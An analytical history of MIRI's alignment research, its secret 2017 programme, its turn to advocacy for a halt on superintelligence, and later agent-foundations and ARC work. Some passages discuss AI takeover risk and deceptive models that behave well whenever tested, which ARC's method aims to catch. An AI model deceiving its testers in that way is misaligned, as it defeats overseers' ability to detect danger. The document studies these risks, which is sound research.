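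The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the work around 2015. MIRI's engineers built software to test the researchers' intuitions. They wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language closely linked to mathematical logic, and MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. Soares didn't expect the new methods to compete with machine learning on speed or ease of use, or to classify images any time soon.

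Soares hoped to gain "deconfusion", which he described as becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, he had been puzzled that infinity plus eight could still be infinity. By twenty, he had learned the concepts that mathematicians had worked out and was no longer puzzled. He thought researchers were still similarly confused about ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a goal.

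The programme addressed one known weakness of agent foundations. MIRI had found that only an unusual kind of mathematician could speed up the older research, but it believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new work. Hiring them was slower than MIRI had hoped. In 2017 it set a goal of adding ten research staff over the next two years, and by its 2018 fundraiser it reported a gain of two.

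### Private by default

MIRI disclosed almost none of the technical details. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it specifically decided to release them.

One reason was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic, which tracks how large the error in a calculation could be, with probability theory. Interval arithmetic doesn't make computers faster, so publishing it would have done no harm. Probability theory can't recognise a cat on its own, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. Soares thought it very hard to know in advance which kind of idea a piece of research would turn out to be.

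Soares also said that researchers, including himself, had been avoiding whole lines of thought because those ideas might have dangerous uses. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Secrecy also saved time on explaining the work, and Soares doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas.

Soares expected the policy to make it considerably harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money, collaborate and get useful criticism, but he thought the research would still go faster overall. The worry about helping AI developers was reasonable if the research succeeded. But the policy removed outside criticism from a project whose progress was already hard to judge. Soares acknowledged that the case for it rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

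Outsiders could not check the private work the way reviewers had checked MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016. In 2018, for example, Soares wrote that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem of trusting a smarter successor, but readers could not check it until the paper came out, which he said would be "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

Zollman's model gives some reason to let a small group work separately, but the wider community benefits only if the group's results eventually reach it. If the group keeps its failures private, others may repeat them.

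### "Largely failed"

In December 2019 MIRI said the research was making steady progress, but that it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) included a statement by Soares that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI told supporters in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling the work back and looking for "new angles of attack".

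Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. The work stopped partly because he thought it was moving too slowly to finish before other people built human-level AI. He and others still had some hope in the theory. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to different experiments.

This statement was about the research MIRI began in 2017, though people sometimes take it as MIRI's verdict on agent foundations. Work in the tradition of the 2014 agenda had continued alongside that research on a smaller scale. MIRI named two theoretical frameworks as its most interesting public work of 2020. Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describe agency without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism" is a theory of reasoning for cases where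 all of the reasoner's hypotheses may be false. Another MIRI researcher, Evan Hubinger, had spent much of the year comparing proposals for aligning machine-learning systems.

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, later said that "the research push of 2020/2021" was absolutely the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. His dates don't fit the 2017 project, which Soares had already declared a failure by the end of 2020. But Sabien describes an ambitious project with many people and a speculative idea, which does fit, so he may have misremembered the years. He could also mean a later attempt to revive the project.

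Kitcher's model shows that a bet can be the right choice and still fail. To judge this one, an outsider would need to know what the idea was, how likely it had seemed to work and what else the same people could have done. MIRI kept the idea private, so Sabien's opinion is hard to check. He admits that the project achieved almost nothing, whereas he thinks the agent foundations team produced a lot of good research, so he is at least not defending everything MIRI did.

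### New projects and old assumptions

MIRI doesn't seem to have been locked into its 2014 agenda in these years. It wrote a second agenda while the first was producing its best result. It compared its predictions with what it had achieved, and published scores that made its new work look bad. After about three years it said publicly that its largest project had failed, although outsiders couldn't see the project and MIRI could have protected its reputation by keeping quiet. It also held no formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted to wait until its plans were firmer, though this was a small sacrifice because it had already raised more than $6 million that year.

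However, Soares described the 2017 research as "quite contiguous" with agent foundations, and told potential recruits that if logical induction didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. MIRI had changed its tools and staff, but still believed that people first needed a principled understanding of how an AI reasons, and that systems built like existing ones would be too opaque to align. The 2016 agenda had moved furthest from this approach by asking how to make something like an existing system safe, and MIRI seems to have put the least effort into it.

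MIRI's staff may be part of the explanation. MIRI had recruited people with a taste for mathematics and fundamental questions, and Taylor's account shows how such people can drift back to problems with a clear mathematical standard even when they are officially assigned to something else. This would make it hard for MIRI to change direction even if no one refused to consider it.

MIRI's leaders did not become more hopeful about other people's approaches after their 2017 project failed, and MIRI said that its next projects were unlikely to resemble what was popular elsewhere. This could be reasonable, because one method's failure doesn't make another more likely to work. But it can make the other method the better choice. Suppose that MIRI's leaders had given their own project a 10% chance of success and the best outside approach 3%. If the failure lowered their estimate for their own project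 to 1%, the outside approach would be three times as promising as theirs, even though its estimate hadn't changed. They could still have reasonably searched for a third approach if they expected to find one with a better chance than 3%.

MIRI's low opinion of the alternatives came partly from the same judgement that had led it to the failed project. Soares acknowledged that the theory behind that project might be flawed. If it was, MIRI also had reason to trust its judgement of other people's work less.

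## MIRI's turn to advocacy, 2020 to 2024

When MIRI lost hope in its 2017 project, it had nothing ready to replace it. It spent two years looking for better research plans, then turned to advocacy. From 2023 it tried to persuade governments to stop anyone from building smarter-than-human AI, and in June 2024 its agent foundations team left. MIRI said it changed direction mainly because time was short and governments had become interested, and it did not disown its theory.

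### Two years without a plan

MIRI (2024) says in its end-of-year update that it first cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. While it looked for new plans in 2021 and 2022, it debated other alignment researchers and helped set up a shared office for groups such as Redwood Research.

Yudkowsky did not find a plan he believed in. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, someone asked what he would have alignment researchers do if he could direct them all, and he began by saying that he didn't know. He thought that almost everyone was avoiding the hard problems in favour of projects sure to produce a publishable paper. He respected Christiano for looking for basic ideas, but thought all of Christiano's ideas were wrong. He expected Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, to get "far too little done far too late". Yudkowsky was willing to consider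 work outside the 2014 agenda, and had a few ideas for machine-learning experiments. But they would have needed a large, secret project staffed by people he trusted, and he wasn't sure how to create one.

On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". A reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, reduces the post to three claims:

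1. Humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work.
2. People should try to maximise the log odds of humanity's survival.
3. The way to do this is to aim at "dying with dignity".

If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. Raising the chance from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, while doubling them from a starting chance of 50% requires reaching about 67%. On this scale, a tiny improvement counts as a large achievement when survival is very unlikely, which gives a pessimist a reason to keep working.

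The reply disputes the third claim. Its writer found the slogan depressing and preferred to think like a losing card player who plays for the few cards that could still win. The dispute was about motivation and did not settle which research might work.

The date and title of the post led some readers to wonder whether MIRI had given up. A MIRI employee explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the title was a joke but the pessimism was sincere. The employee added that MIRI was not committed to staying pessimistic whatever happened, and that not all its researchers shared the pessimism. In a survey a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the risk of a bad outcome from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five answers can't represent the whole team, but three of the respondents gave success a much better chance than Yudkowsky did.

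The pessimism also predated the turn to advocacy. According to a newspaper's paraphrase, Soares in 2014 gave only a 5% chance that people would build sufficient safeguards into advanced AI, yet MIRI was expanding its research at the time. Since MIRI had done research despite poor odds before, something else must have changed to cause the turn.

### Too little time for any approach

Bourgon's January 2024 strategy update starts from the claim that the alignment field is very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. He wrote that progress across the field, "including at MIRI", had been small compared with what was needed. He thought most of the field was either working on matters unrelated to the central difficulties or assuming those difficulties away.

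MIRI also came to expect advanced AI sooner. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible that people could build extremely dangerous AI with few or no new ideas. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers how soon they expected artificial general intelligence. The median answer was nine years. The mean was higher, at 14.6, partly because one person said 52. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says that its staff would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

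Some people outside MIRI also thought that alignment research was in a poor state. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* said that very little work addressed the core difficulties and came with a plan for solving them within five years. OpenAI had about seven researchers on its scalable alignment team, out of roughly 400 employees. But with fewer than 2% of a leading company's staff working on the problem, slow progress might have been a sign of neglect as much as of difficulty, and more researchers might have helped. The post also said that OpenAI wanted to hire more but could not find enough great ones.

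MIRI thought that its own research and other people's would both come too late, and that much of the other research was aimed at the wrong problems. It did not conclude that machine-learning alignment was the better approach.

MIRI also did not decide that its theoretical questions were mistaken. Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Anyone who agrees, and also thinks that building it without understanding it would be fatal, still needs someone to solve alignment eventually, even if a halt postpones the problem.

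### Governments that might listen

For years MIRI thought a worldwide agreement would be so hard to reach and enforce that even slow technical research offered more hope. MIRI changed its mind in 2023 because of the public response to AI. ChatGPT had set off a much wider discussion of the dangers, and that March Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. His article was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

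Yudkowsky wanted an agreement that governments would enforce, by military force if necessary. In the forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader explained that Yudkowsky was asking governments for a clear policy on strikes against a "rogue datacenter", not for any particular strike. Some readers thought a treaty might well need such a threat, and others thought he had gone much too far.

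MIRI got a better reception from the public and policymakers than it had expected. There were other signs that people took the risk from AI seriously. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

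This was good evidence that politicians would discuss the danger, but much weaker evidence that they would stop a valuable industry. Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of. MIRI told its newsletter readers in April 2024 that it had become more hopeful about agreements only "relatively speaking".

MIRI had also changed its view of its own role. In 2013 it left outreach largely to others. In its 2024 end-of-year update, MIRI said that few scientists were explaining the situation candidly to policymakers or the public, and that it had a record of getting such ideas noticed.

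### The case for a halt, and the dissent

MIRI therefore made an international halt its main goal. It wanted the halt to last until people understood AI far better and could keep dangerous systems away from malicious or careless users. If governments would not yet agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to later shut down a dangerous project or the whole field. It planned to continue some alignment research at a lower priority.

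One person at MIRI disagreed, and Bourgon included the dissent in a footnote to the update. The dissenter supported a short-term push for regulation but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage over the longer term. In the dissenter's view, MIRI should hire more people to run experiments, help work out how regulators could measure safety, and use its experience with agent foundations to develop theory that supported regulation. This person also expected more in the next one to three years from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation.

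Several readers of the update raised a different problem, which is what people would do with the time a halt gave them. Some arithmetic helps here. Let *h* be the chance of a long halt, *a* the chance that someone solves alignment if there is one, and *b* the chance that someone solves it without one. The overall chance of success is

ha + (1 − h)b = b + h(a − b).

Suppose the chance of a halt (*h*) is 2%, the chance of solving alignment with a halt (*a*) is 50%, and the chance without one (*b*) is 1%. The overall chance of solving it is about 2%. Doubling either *h* or *b* raises that to about 3%. MIRI's choice was reasonable if MIRI could do more to raise the chance of a halt than the chance of success without one. But if nobody uses the halt for research, *a* is no bigger than *b*, and the halt adds nothing to the chance of ever solving alignment, though people would still gain the years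 it lasted.

Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people at present levels of ability should not attempt alignment at all, a position that does not favour agent foundations. In their view, people should first find ways to make humans more intelligent, for example by running a copy of a human brain on a computer, and leave alignment to these smarter successors. Yudkowsky has said that his message is to "back off and augment", not to back off and find a clever theory. The success of a halt would then depend on another difficult research programme, which MIRI was not carrying out itself.

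One reader pointed out that people can build a research field from nothing after a halt begins if it lasts indefinitely, but they need trained researchers ready at the start if it is short or fragile. The reader was arguing for work on brain emulation, but the point applies equally to alignment theory. Another reader feared that MIRI would fail in politics and only discourage people from doing technical work.

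MIRI does not have to do everything itself, because Christiano, who had disagreed with it about research for years, now also supports a slowdown. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that nobody can yet rely on any available fix for the cheating and deception that current training produces. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers go as fast as they can. He also leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* summarises his proposal as a pause in improving the algorithms behind frontier AI while people work on security and alignment, lasting until both are ready.

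His position answers the objection better than MIRI's does, because it specifies research for people to do now. But he can support both a slowdown and theoretical research partly because he thinks today's researchers have a realistic chance of making progress. Someone who thought that chance was low, as Yudkowsky does, would see less point in the research.

### The agent foundations team leaves

In mid-2024 MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI improved rapidly, they became more pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in time and turned to other priorities.

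MIRI's leaders considered keeping the team, either by changing what it worked on or by making it an independent group. MIRI would have administered that group with money given for the purpose, as it already did for AI Impacts. The leaders decided that parting ways was best but did not explain why. They praised the team for "some stellar work" and for truly attempting one of humanity's most crucial challenges.

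Organisations usually praise departing staff, so the praise is weak evidence of what MIRI's leaders thought of the research. The explanation about time is more informative because it matches what the leaders had been saying publicly since 2021. MIRI was also not short of money, with reserves of about $16 million at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years. However, it was unsure whether the donors who had funded its research would also fund advocacy.

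The way MIRI works may also be part of the explanation. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 appeal, Sabien says that projects there pretty much only have a chance when someone with a clear and ambitious vision takes ownership of them. By 2024 the two people who had sponsored agent foundations no longer wanted to. The team may still have had good ideas and willing researchers, but it had lost its strongest supporters inside MIRI.

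Sabien calls the team "a slam dunk at the time" and says many of its ideas have become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. He was defending MIRI's record to possible donors, but his view shows that someone could support the turn to advocacy without thinking the earlier research was a mistake.

The decision counts against the idea that MIRI was locked into agent foundations, because MIRI closed its best-known programme while it could still afford to run it. But MIRI had kept the team for more than three years after it began cutting back its research, so a critic could say it acted slowly.

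### What the advocacy has produced

MIRI's biggest success in reaching the public has been Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a bestseller published in September 2025. MIRI reports that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026. MIRI's governance team also drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, and Bourgon gave evidence to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

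Legislators have since proposed part of what MIRI wants. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills in the United States and Britain. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the American one, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also stop the training of systems above a set amount of computing power, initially 10²⁵ operations, until the department had enough staff and had written its safety rules.

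The bill's pause, which would end once a department is running, is much less than the halt MIRI calls for, and an American law would not bind other countries. By November both versions of the bill were still in committee. The dissenter's doubt that regulation would come quickly has therefore been right so far, nearly three years after the update.

The November elections improved the prospects for AI legislation, but a presidential veto remains the main obstacle. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects the Democrats to have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 290 and 67 votes, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Public opinion is more favourable. Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too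 slowly, and that four in five want safety rules even if these slow development. Support for safety rules does not necessarily mean support for the halt MIRI wants.

An international agreement would be harder still. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the AI risk consultancy Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He also says nobody has the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped. He and his brother Edouard expect governments to act only after an AI disaster that kills people, and want the means of enforcement ready by then. MIRI's policy work would still be useful in that case, since somebody needs to have a workable agreement prepared.

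It is also hard to tell how much of the political change MIRI caused. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill came amid calls from industry and government to pause the most advanced development. Soares says in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that a weaker form of his view, that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction, has become mainstream among AI researchers. But by then researchers had many other reasons to worry, including that summer's attack on Hugging Face. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes being "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book and feeling the danger only after the summer's incidents.

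The book also did not keep everyone thinking about extinction from AI. In 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced Soares as someone still worried about it after the public had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's parties.

MIRI turned to advocacy in response to evidence. Its researchers saw AI improve faster than some of them expected and found politicians more receptive than they expected, and they changed their plan within a year. That meets half of the definition of a healthy correction. The other half is that the change came in time to matter, which depends on a halt that has not happened.

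Advocacy could create its own lock-in, because an institute can quietly drop a line of mathematical research much more easily than it could withdraw a conclusion that it has put in the title of a bestseller and hired staff to promote.

### Does a shortage of time count against the earlier focus?

A project can become less worthwhile without anyone learning anything bad about it. Suppose that in 2014 a theory needed 20 years of work, and there was a 50% chance that powerful AI would take at least that long to arrive. Ten years later the researchers are halfway done, but the chance that they will get another ten years has fallen to 20%. Perhaps they should stop, although they chose well and kept to their schedule. If the AI forecast had instead stayed the same but they had discovered that 30 more years of work remained, their chances would also have fallen, but because of something they had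 learned about the theory.

In explaining its turn to advocacy, MIRI stressed the rapid progress of AI in its announcement about the agent foundations team, and said in its end-of-year update that alignment research had gone far too slowly, both at MIRI and elsewhere. Slow progress is some evidence against MIRI's research programme, but if MIRI was right that everyone else was too slow as well, it is little evidence that MIRI should have chosen a different one. Critics who think research on learned systems has done better will judge MIRI's choice more harshly.

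A theory that takes decades to develop can help only if advanced AI is decades away, so MIRI's focus on its 2014 agenda was partly a bet that AI would arrive slowly. That bet was not unusual in 2014, and according to Yudkowsky, Open Philanthropy was still making a similar one years later.

The focus on agent foundations was harder to defend by 2017, when Open Philanthropy's advisors had pointed out this weakness and MIRI's own researchers had begun to expect human-level AI sooner. MIRI then started another ambitious search for new foundations, which proved too slow. MIRI could reply that it saw no better option until governments began to listen in 2023. That is a fair defence of not turning to advocacy earlier, but it doesn't explain why MIRI put so little effort into research that might have produced results sooner.

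## Agent foundations after MIRI

When the agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024, no other institution was ready to take it in. Its members continued as independent researchers while work on learned systems kept growing. By 2025, theories of agency made up only a few per cent of published AI safety research. Alignment research may now focus too little on theory, even if it once focused too much on it.

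### Paying for the work

About a month after losing his job, Demski wrote that MIRI's decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of 2024, and that he had since been applying for grants and looking for work. He opened an account on Patreon, a site where supporters make monthly payments, but did not expect it to become his main income. One supporter soon took the $500 option, and readers urged him to offer larger ones, up to $10,000 a month. Grants and donations have paid for his research in 2025 and 2026, and he has begun raising money for 2027.

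Others tried to set the team up elsewhere. One supporter had drafted an open letter asking MIRI to keep the team, partly so that the theory would be ready if AI systems could one day help with the research. After talking to the team, the supporter decided they would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work and let them set their own agenda. But the members had not agreed on a leader or a research plan, and another observer thought it would be a mistake to push them into one.

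A new network, AFFINE, applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI staff and received only small amounts. Its organisers then expected people to keep applying for money separately. The small grants may mean that the funder thought little of the research, or that it saw no organisation able to use a large sum. Working separately lets people explore more directions, which is an advantage in Zollman's model but a disadvantage if developing the theory requires a critical mass of people working together.

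Demski also had the impression that secrecy had slowed MIRI's research significantly during its years of private work, because private work gets less feedback, although Soares had expected it to speed the work up overall. He had found it hard to see how secret results would do any good. MIRI staff had assumed that something would happen if they discovered something good enough, but it was unclear what. Demski now publishes more and holds some of his research calls in public.

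### The successor problem, ten years on

Demski's main programme, which he calls tiling agents, continues the 2014 work on trusting a smarter successor. He asks when an agent that can change itself will preserve certain properties, especially those that make it safe. The agent could redesign almost everything else about itself, but it needs general grounds for trusting a more intelligent version of itself, such as an understanding of that version's goals.

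Demski's paper "Understanding Trust", written with two people he had mentored, treats self-modification as a special kind of action that always works and whose effects the agent knows in advance. A follow-up, "Communication & Trust", drops this assumption and allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. For example, a robot that carries its own computer down a flight of stairs takes this risk without meaning to change itself. The new assumption suits agents like Emmy, whose brains are part of the world they act on, though Demski calls the follow-up an incremental improvement.

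Demski now places most of his hope in "Condensation", a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat. He thinks it may help researchers define agency, alignment and willingness to accept correction in a way that still works when a mind changes the concepts it uses to describe the world. He has also published some ideas for machine learning, and someone has offered to test them. So even the researcher who stayed closest to the 2014 agenda has gone beyond its problems and methods.

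### How small a share theory now has

The 2025 *Shallow review of technical AI safety*, by a team at Arb Research, is the fullest recent survey of the field. It covers the year to 30 November 2025 and lists papers and posts under about 70 research agendas. The totals below add up those lists, excluding the separate lists for each AI company.

| Area | Agendas | Papers and posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
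| Training, monitoring and controlling models | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability (studying the inside of networks) | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Everything else | 14 | 100 | 13% |

Theory here includes work on whether AI systems will accept correction and on mathematical explanations of neural networks. The agendas closest to MIRI's old research are agent foundations (10 items), tiling agents (4), natural abstractions (10) and the learning-theoretic agenda (6). Together they make up 30 of the 772 items, or about 4%. The gap is probably larger when measured by number of people. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people work, "in some sense", on adjusting models after their initial training, which is one of the activities in the first row. In 2016, MIRI's seven research fellows made up about half of the technical researchers at the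 organisations AI Impacts counted.

These counts are rough. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each agenda, and their *Methodology* lists several other limits. The same work can appear under more than one agenda. A language model first sorted some 3,000 links, and people then checked the results by hand. The reviewers used only public information and mostly captured problems that are easy to write papers about, which probably puts theory at a disadvantage, but they also searched every post on the Alignment Forum, where many theorists publish. Some mistakes got through. AE Studio, a company whose research the review covers, complained that three titles listed for it matched nothing it had published, and suspected that a language model had invented them.

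None of these problems is likely to turn 4% into a large share. But a small share does not mean people abandoned theory. *Methodology* estimates that the field grows about 20% a year, and at that rate a group that stays the same size loses half its share in about four years. MIRI researchers wrote about five papers on highly reliable agent design in 2016, while the review lists 14 items on agent foundations and tiling agents alone, though many may be short posts.

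Kitcher's rule for dividing people between two methods gives a rough idea of what share would be reasonable. Suppose that research on learned systems is ten times as promising as theories of agency, and that both respond equally quickly to extra people. With *N* people in the field, the best share for theory is

1/2 − ln 10 / (2kN),

where *k* again measures how quickly the methods respond. If the whole field working on one method would bring it to 90% of its full potential, the best share for theory is zero. At 95% it is about 12%, and at 99% it is 25%. So a share of 4% could be too high, or only a third of what it should be, depending on a number that nobody knows. But for any fixed *k*, the best share for the less promising method rises as the field grows, and the actual share of theory seems to have fallen.

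The present concentration also differs from that of 2014, when nearly everyone working full-time on technical alignment was at a single institute. Research on learned systems includes dozens of agendas, some of which compete. If the best method for training a model turns out to be useless, researchers may still learn something by looking inside the model. But most of these agendas assume that studying current systems will help with much more capable ones. The small amount of work that does not depend on this assumption gives the field some protection if it is wrong.

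### Natural abstractions

In the 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein asked how an agent could find diamonds in a model of the world that describes only particles. The natural abstractions programme, which descends from that work and is associated with the researcher John Wentworth, studies more generally how minds learn concepts and when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's. If people and AI systems form similar concepts, a developer might be able to find the concept of a diamond, or of harm, inside a system that learned it on its own.

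This would be useful for research on neural networks, but researchers in the programme have yet to show that they can achieve it. A critic of agent foundations points out that Wentworth tried to close the gap between theory and practice quickly by building a product, but failed. Two years earlier, Wentworth himself had written that faster progress than expected in theory, combined with slower progress in practice, could be a warning sign. One failed product is weak evidence against a theory of concepts, but building one is the kind of test that MIRI's critics had wanted theorists to attempt.

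### Estimating disasters that tests would miss

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has a more concrete plan. It wants to calculate the probability that a model will do something catastrophic from the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, without waiting for a failure. If a model does something catastrophic once in every million uses, a million random tests would have about a 37% chance of finding nothing, but a billion uses would produce about 1,000 catastrophes.

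A tiny program shows why this might be possible. Suppose it reads 30 random binary digits and fails only if all of them are 1. A million tests would almost certainly miss the problem, but someone who reads the program can calculate that its chance of failure is (1/2)^30, or about one in a billion. A neural network is much harder to read, because its behaviour depends on interactions between enormous numbers of weights that nobody chose.

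Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives a personal account of the plan, which has four steps:

1. Watch a model during training and detect each new piece of structure that appears in its weights.
2. Use that structure to improve a method for estimating how the model will behave.
3. Estimate the probability of a catastrophe on the kinds of input the model will really receive.
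4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

ARC wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to a model's parts, so a researcher who sees two neurons active together in 100 examples may not conclude that they usually are. The purpose is to catch a deceptive model that behaves well whenever people test it. Checking neurons one at a time would not be enough, because the deception would lie in how they work together. ARC therefore tries to break the calculation into simple parts that cannot coordinate. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

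The programme's central claim is the Matching Sampling Principle. It holds that for every type of network and every level of precision, some mechanistic method does at least as well as random testing, on average over random networks of that type. ARC's best result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network. Given the weights θ of a network *f*, its algorithm estimates the average output over random inputs,

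E[f_θ(x)], with x drawn from a normal distribution.

On average over random choices of θ, it reaches a given accuracy with less computation than random testing does. This matters because random testing needs a hundred times as many tests to make the typical error ten times smaller.

A method that is accurate on average over random networks could be badly wrong about a particular trained network, because training gives a network structure that random weights don't have. Any dangerous behaviour would be part of that structure. The first two steps of ARC's plan are meant to address this problem, but ARC still needs the tools to carry them out. It also needs a way to describe the inputs that a product like ChatGPT receives, and an exact definition of the behaviour to aim for. The MATS training programme's profile *Michael Winer (Mike Winer)* describes his research as beating testing "in toy setups".

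Even so, ARC has avoided two of the 2014 agenda's problems. Its theory is meant for networks that developers train, so it could be useful even if nobody builds an AI with carefully designed reasoning. Researchers can also quickly check whether the method works by comparing its estimate for a small network with the results of many tests. Critics of agent foundations have asked for this kind of empirical testing for years.

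ARC is still very small, with eight employees, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian account of a *New York Times* profile of Winer. Winer puts the chance that people lose control of powerful AI within five years at about 50%, and the chance that ARC helps to prevent a catastrophe at 1%. He thinks that 1% is enough to make the work worthwhile. That is reasonable if other work would not do more, but even he, having chosen this research, doesn't expect it to succeed.

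### Mathematics, science or neither

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) tried to explain why so many people find the subject hard to understand. Science normally starts with an observation and looks for a theory to explain it, while mathematics starts with axioms and need not describe anything real. Altair, whose research group Dovetail studies the mathematics of AI agents, wants to understand a real phenomenon, but almost entirely by mathematical or philosophical methods. He thinks this can work because agency does not depend on what an agent is made of. He also says that powerful agents don't exist yet, and that theorists lack understanding more than they lack data.

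An anonymous commenter who does not work in AI safety replied that for every mathematical model that captures something important about the world, a vast number of equally elegant ones do not, and we can tell them apart only by observation. People remember the pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest. The commenter added that theorists don't have to wait for powerful agents, since they can already study people and language models. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, there is no reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI. Soares himself expects the first such minds to be disorganized, with no clearly separate goal, so they may resemble the systems the theory leaves out more than they resemble an ideal agent.

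The user aysja defended the theorists by listing ideas that began with hard thinking and no new experiment, including Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and Turing's model of a computer. Aysja also pointed out that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that a few such ideas account for much of scientific progress. The critic answered that scientists accepted the theories only after testing and correcting them.

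Both are right about different stages of research. The examples show that people can find an important concept without experiments, but not that they can tell which concepts are important without experiments. Altair accepts this more than his post suggests. He told the critic that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he doesn't have such a theory, and he thinks it may take a few more years.

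His favourite comparison is with the theory of computation, which people worked out before they had modern computers. He had suggested that Turing wanted to understand computation to build better machines, but two readers objected that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics and that his ideas proved useful to engineers later. Another reader, Mateusz Bagiński, found the comparison persuasive but not conclusive. Agency might resemble computation, which has a compact general theory, or it might resemble the complex systems that scientists can understand only by combining theory with observation and simulation. Nobody knows yet which it resembles, and a field that ran no experiments would have trouble finding out.

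At least one theorist has already tested a prediction on existing systems. Cole Wyeth expected language models to predict sequences produced by random computer programs reasonably well without extra training. Theories such as AIXI are built around this kind of prediction. He reports that the models apparently can do this, although he calls the connection very loose. Theorists can therefore test some of their ideas now, but this result provides little evidence about whether an AI will be safe.

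The critic had quoted Richard Ngo's earlier argument that intelligence was unlikely to have a neat theory like those of physics. Ngo replied in the discussion that he had changed his position dramatically and now believes something close to the view he had criticised. He gave little explanation there, so his reply is not much of an argument, but it shows that opinion among alignment researchers has not moved only one way.

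### Whether AI can speed up the theory

MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations mainly because they thought it would take too long, and AI systems that do mathematics might speed it up. X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic hires OpenAI co-founder Karpathy to lead recursive self-improvement team* (May 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Later that year, OpenAI released hundreds of new results. A mathematician at Anthropic believes that he and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems, though Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* notes that nobody has verified the claim.

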